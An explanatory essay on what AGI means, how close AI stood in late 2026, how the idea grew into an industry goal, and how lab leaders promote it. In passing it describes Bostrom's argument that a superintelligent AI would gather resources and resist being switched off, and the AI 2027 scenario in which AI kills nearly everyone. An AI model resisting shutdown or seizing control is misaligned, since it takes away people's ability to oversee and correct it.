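# Belief in AGI, Public Opinion and Social Pressure in the AI Race

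## What is AGI, and who is racing to build it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Several companies have nonetheless announced that they intend to build it, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out in a short collection of definitions. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their staff describe the work as a mission, and some critics compare their belief in AGI to a religion. The public has opinions about the goal but had little part in choosing it, and some people outside the companies are trying to slow the work down. People on all sides of these disputes often mean different things by AGI.

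### Three definitions and one system

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On a plain reading, such work includes nursing and plumbing as well as programming, and the word "autonomous" excludes systems that perform well only with a person steering them.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases its definition on mental abilities rather than the labour market. An AI counts as AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that grew out of more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The AI takes the kinds of test that psychologists give to people and receives a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means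 AGI. Although the theory is well tested, somebody still has to decide how to adapt each test for a machine and how much weight to give each ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, argues that anyone who makes those choices should disclose them.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested grading AI systems on both performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the levels. A general system is "Competent" (Level 2) if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" (Level 5) if it outperforms everyone. "Emerging", the level below these, is roughly that of an unskilled person,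 and general AI systems had not passed it by around 2024. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso system but a narrow one. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists the human mental abilities that an AGI should match, and acknowledges that existing tests neither cover them all nor compare AI with people robustly.

These definitions lead to different conclusions when applied to a real system, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tested it on a range of hard tasks. From a single request, the model worked out how to control a tiny USB keyboard, apparently without any public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When Mollick told it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would alert equipment sales reps to park and water projects before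 they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

The model also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, a job Mollick thinks would have taken people months. It needed more help with this task. The first version was accurate but joyless, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and Mollick had to point out both problems. Mollick judged the model by whether it equals most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and concluded that it "almost" does.

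By the Charter's definition, the answer is a fairly clear no. Mollick had deliberately left out physical work, dealing with people and most jobs, all of which the Charter counts. The model falls short even on desk work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 and five other models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

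The psychological definition requires parity in every ability, so a system with even one deep gap fails. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the systems of 2024 and 2025 failed this way because they knew a great deal but had critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. Fable 5.2 would pass only if it had closed every such gap.

DeepMind's scale has no single threshold for AGI. Mollick's results could support a rating of "Competent" (Level 2) for work on a computer, and perhaps "Expert" for parts of it. Someone who treats Level 2 as the start of AGI could then say that AGI has arrived, while someone using the Charter's definition would say that the same model falls short.

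### Superintelligence, frontier labs and two races

Some definitions are much more demanding. A table in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one that requires AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. That is closer to what most writers call superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Level 5 on DeepMind's ladder is similar, though a system could reach it by being only slightly better than every human.

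A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Lawmakers have begun to treat these companies as a group. In January 2026, METR published a guide for lab staff about the rules for "frontier AI developers" in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable AI first. The phrase can refer to a race between companies or between countries, and people switch between the two meanings without saying so.

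The companies' models are close in capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into one scale. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a newer model, and those two models led the index.

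Years ago, OpenAI said in its Charter that it was concerned about the last stages before AGI becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI referred to the promise again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. But in the Charter it also committed to staying on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI turns out. Any rival can reason the same way, which would give each careful company a reason to speed up.

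Governments compete for military and economic power, and the two usually named are the United States and China. This race and the one between companies intensify each other, since people who want American companies to go faster often cite China. But they are separate races, because OpenAI and Anthropic would go on competing even if China had no AI industry. They would also end differently. A handful of firms could in principle agree to slow down, perhaps with some help from competition law, but rival governments would need something like a treaty and a way to verify compliance.

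### Where AI stood in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can complete, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

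In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure and added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then the newest models could finish work that takes a person about a full working week, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Epoch's index has also sped up. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before they answer). Models without that training have gained 6 points a year.

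ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, which supports the trend. The horizons themselves are less certain. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

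A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real jobs. METR draws them mainly from three technical fields, and a computer can score them. Most real jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. METR's contractors also lack the background knowledge that a regular employee has. So METR itself says that even a time horizon of a full working day would not mean AI could take over all jobs.

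The November report added some tasks that call for judgement. In one that Faisal describes, models designed AI tests for METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, they had rated every model clearly below it. Epoch got similar results when it tried models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October met about two-thirds of the marking criteria on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

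Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this argument most forcefully, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Naam looked at the length of task on which models succeed 80% of the time, a stricter test than METR's usual 50%. In real work, that length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections from METR's chart at the same 80% threshold were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam's data include little or nothing from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two, and critics have also pointed to tasks that were impossible to begin with. Even with generous allowances for both problems, a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

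Other evidence points towards faster progress. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI development inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which then produces still better AI sooner. A simple extrapolation of this loop reaches superintelligence within a year, but Cotra calls that extrapolation naive, and it assumes that nothing slows the loop.

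Informed people disagree widely about how near AGI is. But Naam, the most sceptical of them, calls today's AI capabilities impressive, and nobody in this debate treats AGI as remote speculation.

### Believing, wanting and accepting

Several groups can affect what happens next. Lab leaders set the pace and make the labs' case to the public, while their employees can refuse work, resign or speak out. Investors supply the money, and in 2018 OpenAI already expected to need a lot of it. Governments write the rules and compete with each other. The public votes, uses the products and lives near the data centres. Campaigners try to influence all these groups.

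People often reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) likened METR's chart to a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever is on their minds in a set of inkblots. Techno-optimists saw proof that AGI was close, people worried about safety saw a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure the jobs AI will displace or the chance that it will take over.

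Believing that AGI is possible soon, wanting somebody to build it, and accepting the companies that are building it now are three different attitudes. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) quotes a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI may overtake nearly everybody at nearly every task soon after 2027. People who share this belief about timing can want opposite things. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help. Mowshowitz also thinks everyone will probably die as a result, and points out that society could stop the labs.

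Someone's doubts about when AGI will arrive also don't show whether they oppose it. Naam rejects the forecasts of imminent superintelligence and calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible, but neither view commits anyone to opposing AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* objects to AGI as a goal for the field, and a reader could agree whether AGI is two years away or fifty.

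Wanting AGI is also different from accepting the companies trying to build it. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach beneficial AGI, so on paper even OpenAI can want AGI without insisting on building it itself. A citizen might want a public laboratory to build AGI under strict rules, and object to every company now in the race. Plenty of other people probably use a chatbot every day and have no quarrel with the company behind it, but have never asked for AGI.

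People arguing about AGI often shift between these attitudes. "It is coming anyway, so better that we build it" uses a belief that AGI is coming to argue for accepting it, without addressing whether anybody wants it. People can make the same mistake when reading opinion polls, since a respondent who expects AGI within ten years may be looking forward to it or dreading it.

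## How did AGI grow from a fringe idea into the goal of an industry?

People have imagined thinking machines for about as long as they have had computers. In the mid-1960s I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the idea further by describing an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

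Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He assumed that improvements would keep coming rather than get harder and harder to find, but he had no way of showing this. The paper appeared in a volume of survey articles on computing and attracted no industry money, though Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

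*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea from Good to two popularisers. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted at a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He called its arrival the Singularity because nobody could foresee what would come after it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then charted decades of exponential growth in computing in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and extended the curves past the computing power of the human brain.

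Kurzweil had a personal reason to want this future. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he lost his father to a heart attack after graduating from MIT, spent some time thinking, as an engineer, about how to bring the dead back to life, and came to see a person as a "mind file" that nobody has backed up.

Vinge and Kurzweil brought the idea to a large readership. As Oldenburg and Papyshev point out, the two writers also presented machine superiority as inevitable. That assumption later helped recruit people to build AGI.

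### Finding a name

Most AI researchers in the 1990s avoided the idea of AGI because their field had already promised too much. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for broad advances in AI and new military capabilities. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the initiative as a universally acknowledged failure. During the "AI winter" that followed, funding was scarce and researchers were embarrassed to propose ambitious goals. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel, who remembers that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

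The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The article warned of danger, and the phrase didn't catch on.

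The term reappeared independently around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found the alternatives worse. Kurzweil preferred "strong AI", but that implied all other AI was weak, which seemed rude to the builders of a chess program as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned about Gubrud's article only a few years later.

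The new name sounded respectable because it was close to "AI" and recalled the "general intelligence" that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel openly acknowledged its faults, since no real system is completely general and nobody quite knows what intelligence is. Still, scattered researchers could now organise under a shared name. They held a workshop in 2006 and began a regular series of AGI conferences in 2008. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, counts conferences among the ways the idea reached the mainstream.

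### Summits and the first investors

The AGI conferences mostly gave researchers a place to present papers. The Singularity Summits, which started at Stanford in 2006, brought believers together with wealthy people. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, organised them. Yudkowsky had set out to build superhuman AI but came to believe that it would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe. Kurzweil spoke at the Summits regularly, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped fund them.

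Legg, meanwhile, had met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors at the time would have considered a company whose plan was to "solve intelligence". Hassabis spoke at that year's Summit, and he and Legg used the trip to reach Thiel, who became their first big backer. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, also invested. Both were worried about AI, and Musk later said he had invested mainly to keep an eye on AI.

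Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Legg, who had suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" as a book title about twelve years earlier, was now working on AGI inside one of the richest companies in the world.

Belief in AGI was not the only reason Google bought DeepMind. From 2012 neural networks became much better at recognising images, and DeepMind had built a program that taught itself to play Atari games. Google would probably have wanted its researchers whatever they thought about AGI. But DeepMind might not have lasted long enough to be worth buying if its first investors hadn't taken AGI seriously.

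### Warnings that recruited builders

In 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI far cleverer than people would have reasons to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, whatever its final goal, with few exceptions. People therefore had to learn how to control such a system before they built one. The book was dense but became a bestseller. Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, also recommended it in a 2015 blog post that described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

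In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop the development of AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December the two of them and several others launched OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges from donors. The announcement said it was "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if it were badly designed or misused.

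Altman's email shows how warning about AGI can draw people into building it. Danger alone is a reason not to build AGI, but for people who also believe AGI is inevitable, it becomes a reason to get there before a less careful rival, and so to found, join or fund a lab. Warnings can also attract investors more directly, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation sounds powerful enough to make a lot of money.

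The pattern repeated. In 2021 a group of senior OpenAI staff who were unhappy with the company's direction, partly over safety, left and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. That same month he incorporated xAI to compete with them.

### From ChatGPT to AI 2027

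Until late 2022, the idea of AGI was known mainly to technology executives, some philosophers and the readers of certain blogs. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which within two months had an estimated 100 million users, who could see that machines were getting smarter without reading Bostrom or Kurzweil. The AI Now Institute regards chatbots as brilliant marketing for AGI, because companies could present them as proof that more big, unexpected advances were coming.

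The warnings now had a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the pause letter and collected tens of thousands of signatures. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading labs, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had done most to develop neural networks. Their support made it harder for politicians and editors to dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction.

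In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, online. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and found it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also founded an investment firm with the same name, which a year later was managing more than $1.5 billion.

*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, and four co-authors described, sometimes month by month, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. In one of its two endings, the developers slow down in time, and in the other, AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario spread through podcasts and newspapers, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

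Many researchers were unconvinced. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the rapid progress of 2026 and might answer differently now, but at the time executives and officials were far more confident about AGI than much of the field.

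Company earnings calls give some idea of how far talk of AI in general has spread. Executives at 337 companies in the S&P 500 index mentioned "AI" on their calls for the first quarter of 2026, according to the financial data firm FactSet. That was 68% of the calls and the highest number in ten years. Shares in those companies had risen 12.7% on average since the end of March, compared with 2.6% for companies that didn't mention AI. Technology firms are especially likely to mention AI, so the mentions themselves may have had little to do with the difference. FactSet counted mentions of "AI", not "AGI", and some executives may only have been talking about products such as customer-service chatbots.

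### Were the warnings good for business?

The AI Now Institute argues that the people who warned most loudly about existential risk did as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It says they made flawed systems look all-powerful and encouraged the idea that America must keep those systems from China. AI Now compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes a similar complaint from James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities: "The loudest prophets of superintelligence are those building the very systems they warn against". O'Sullivan worries that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

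The usual reply is that the warnings were sincere, and the history mostly supports it. Good had no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt or severely restrict the development of superintelligence, which a group promoting the industry would be unlikely to request. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the institute's position with a 2023 manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist heavily invested in technology. Andreessen treats caution about AI as an enemy of progress, which suggests that the warnings were not simply good for business.

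The warnings led to safety research and government action as well as new labs. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, and a small academic field grew up around grants like that one. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up a state institute to test frontier models. The laws on frontier developers in California and New York deal largely with catastrophic risks. Other campaigners also influenced regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that scholars who focus on present harms, such as bias and surveillance, informed the European Union's AI Act.

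But even sincere warnings can fuel the race. Altman may have meant every word of his email to Musk, and it still led to another lab. AI Now, however, overstates the influence of such warnings. Better chips, better neural networks and a hundred million ChatGPT users surely did more for the industry than any philosopher, and AI Now doesn't try to compare their effects. The warnings probably mattered most in the early years, when interest came from a few worried rich men rather than ordinary investors.

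### The AGI clause

For several years AGI was also a term in a commercial contract. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause fitted OpenAI's mission, since no single company was supposed to own AGI. It also gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft one to deny it.

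The two companies therefore needed a definition that lawyers could use, unlike "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's Charter. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported the definition they had agreed on in 2023. OpenAI would have reached AGI when it had systems capable of earning the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Under this definition, a system that could make Nobel Prize-worthy discoveries would not count as AGI unless it could also earn those profits.

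In October 2025 the companies revised their deal. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A lot of money still depended on AGI, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI.

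That arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison read those words as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

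OpenAI could now talk about reaching AGI without starting a dispute over billions of dollars. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman may have been sincere, but under the new contract his statement had much smaller consequences for OpenAI than it would have had a year earlier.

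### From AGI to "Super Intelligence"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, according to Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’ after OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that it had arrived years earlier with the first large language models, which could barely put an argument together but could be asked about anything. He thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, tried Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but lacked a creative spark.

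Some company leaders had already started using other terms. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he disliked "AGI" and preferred "powerful AI", and Altman said in 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, named his next company Safe Superintelligence, and within a year investors valued it at about $30 billion. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Companies have an obvious reason to name a more distant goal if they think they are close to AGI or are tired of arguing about whether it has arrived.

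In late September 2026, President Donald Trump gave "superintelligence" another meaning by ordering federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the order borrows the definition of artificial intelligence in existing law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which probably includes email spam filters.

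Leaders adopted the label "super intelligence" partly for public relations. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reported that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a backlash against AI and data centres and hoped a new label would help. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*, Huang began to call data centres "superintelligence factories", and Musk said his company SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI.

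Other companies were less committed. Some representatives told Lawler, off the record, that they would say "SI" with the president and the federal government, while others didn't expect the term to catch on anywhere else. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred the name "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Giella found that most federal officials were complying by December, but that several agencies were still using both terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects on one of its lists had "AI" in their names.

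## How do AI company leaders make the case for AGI to the public?

In the autumn of 2024, two chief executives made the case for AGI in essays about how AI could improve people's lives. On September 23, Altman published "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words, on his personal website. He predicted a future in which "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Within a day, Cyzone published a ChatGPT translation of the full essay for readers in China, titled *Sam Altman最新雄文*. In October, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is many times longer than Altman's essay (and unrelated to the 2025 work on Kurzweil with the same title). He predicted that AI would help to cure or prevent most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150.

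### How a promise becomes a requirement

One sociological idea that helps to explain such essays is the sociotechnical imaginary, a vision of a good future reached through technology. Institutions share this vision and act it out in public, and their money and staff keep it going. It is more than a forecast because it describes a future that people ought to want. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies their definition to AI companies: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures".

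Barkett worries that AI companies, which nobody elected, now play the role that the American government played in the 1950s when it promoted its "Atoms for Peace" programme. The government offered the world cheap power and new medicine, and presented itself as the proper guardian of nuclear technology, but voters could remove it from office.

The sociology of expectations studies the effects of promises before anyone knows whether they are true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) point out that expectations matter most for technologies that have not reached the market, because these still need investors' money but have not been shown to be useful. Barkett draws on *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) for the related point that a promise attracts funding, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come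 true.

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. When somebody says that a technology is possible and would be valuable, funders and rivals start to plan around it. Researchers who accepted money because of the promise then have to deliver, and competitors feel they have to join. His example was the worldwide race for high-definition television, which governments and electronics firms joined long before most viewers had asked for a sharper picture. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe a similar route from vague promises to requirements, funding and protected projects.

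Altman writes that putting AI "into the hands of as many people as possible" requires cheap, abundant computing, which takes a lot of energy and chips. If we don't build enough, he argues, AI will become a resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. This argument gives readers who like the idea of a virtual tutor for every child a reason to support power stations and data centres.

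OpenAI has since adopted Altman's phrase in its public communications. In August 2026 the company started a blog called "Intelligence Age", which Ball (2026) opened with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post asking how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights. OpenAI also published policy proposals called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* warned readers to expect self-interest, but judged the proposals more comprehensive than anything policymakers had produced. This is one magazine's opinion, but it is an example of the kind of authority Barkett describes.

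### Two essays, four moves

Barkett compared the two essays and found four rhetorical moves in both. One is to reject the role of prophet before making sweeping predictions. Amodei writes that he is often put off by AI leaders who sound "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and that it is dangerous to view technological goals "in essentially religious terms". He then predicts the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness and, if all goes well, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. Barkett's example from Altman is a sentence admitting that the story won't be entirely positive, but that sentence is about risk. A better example is Altman's claim that nobody can do the future justice "by trying to write about it now", which he follows in the next paragraph with forecasts of a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics".

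Barkett argues that Amodei's disclaimers are not ordinary hedging, because a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it. This seems unfair to Amodei, who does narrow his claims. He lists things that intelligence can't speed up much, such as experiments on living cells, and for that reason doubts that AI could deliver a century of biological progress in one year. Barkett calls the list a real analytical effort but says that it mainly makes Amodei's remaining numbers look calculated. By that standard, no hedge could count in a writer's favour. Barkett also misquotes Amodei as using the phrase "quasi-religious". Amodei's actual words mean nearly the same thing, but the error matters in a study of wording.

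Both authors also present AGI as the next step of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age to the Industrial Age, and says that "compute, energy, and human will" pave the path to the next one. He explains how we got here by saying that "deep learning worked", and adds in the next sentence that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". Barkett takes the first statement as a sign that Altman has hidden all the choices that companies and investors made, but the second does mention a choice, though not who made it.

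Amodei makes a moral case for AGI. He thinks that simple intuitions about fairness lead people towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get them there sooner. Barkett concludes that this makes anyone who opposes AGI seem to oppose moral progress. But Amodei is less certain than this suggests, since he also writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett's argument is stronger on the technology itself, because Amodei says that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything, and he never considers whether people might decide against it.

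Both essays mention risks, but usually follow them with a reason not to worry too much. Altman expects AI to disrupt labour markets but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He says that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter would find our prosperity unimaginable. Amodei concedes that clinical trials are slow, but argues that drugs that work very well get through quickly, so medicine could still change radically in five to ten years. His optimism is partly deliberate, since he set out to describe a world in which everything goes right. In January 2026 he published a sequel about what could go wrong. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worried that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating the dangers.

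The last move makes the company seem indispensable without advertising it. Barkett argues that a company doesn't have to call itself necessary if it can describe a wonderful future that nobody can reach without its product. Altman never names OpenAI. He first uses "we" to mean all of humanity, which learned over thousands of years to melt sand into computer chips, and later to mean whoever has to build enough infrastructure. Amodei names Anthropic four times (Barkett counts two) but doesn't mention its revenue or investors. He ends by saying that "we have the opportunity to play some small role" in bringing about the future he describes.

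The world's poor benefit most in these leaders' visions of AGI but had no part in writing them. Amodei discusses an "opt-out problem", in which people refuse the benefits of AI, and compares these people to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. He rejects coercion and hopes that better public understanding of science will help. This is an odd response to disagreement, because some of these people may fully understand what is on offer and still not want it.

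Barkett thinks that two rivals with different cultures wrote such similar essays because their companies are in the same position: they need public permission for something enormous, and few outsiders can judge their work. A simpler explanation is that Amodei was a senior employee of OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and both men had spent years among people who discussed superintelligence in these terms. Barkett's study can't separate the two explanations because it covers only two texts, read by one person, with no other company for comparison. As Barkett acknowledges, it also has no evidence about how audiences reacted, so finding out whether the essays persuaded anybody would take surveys and experiments.

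### Can anyone check the promises?

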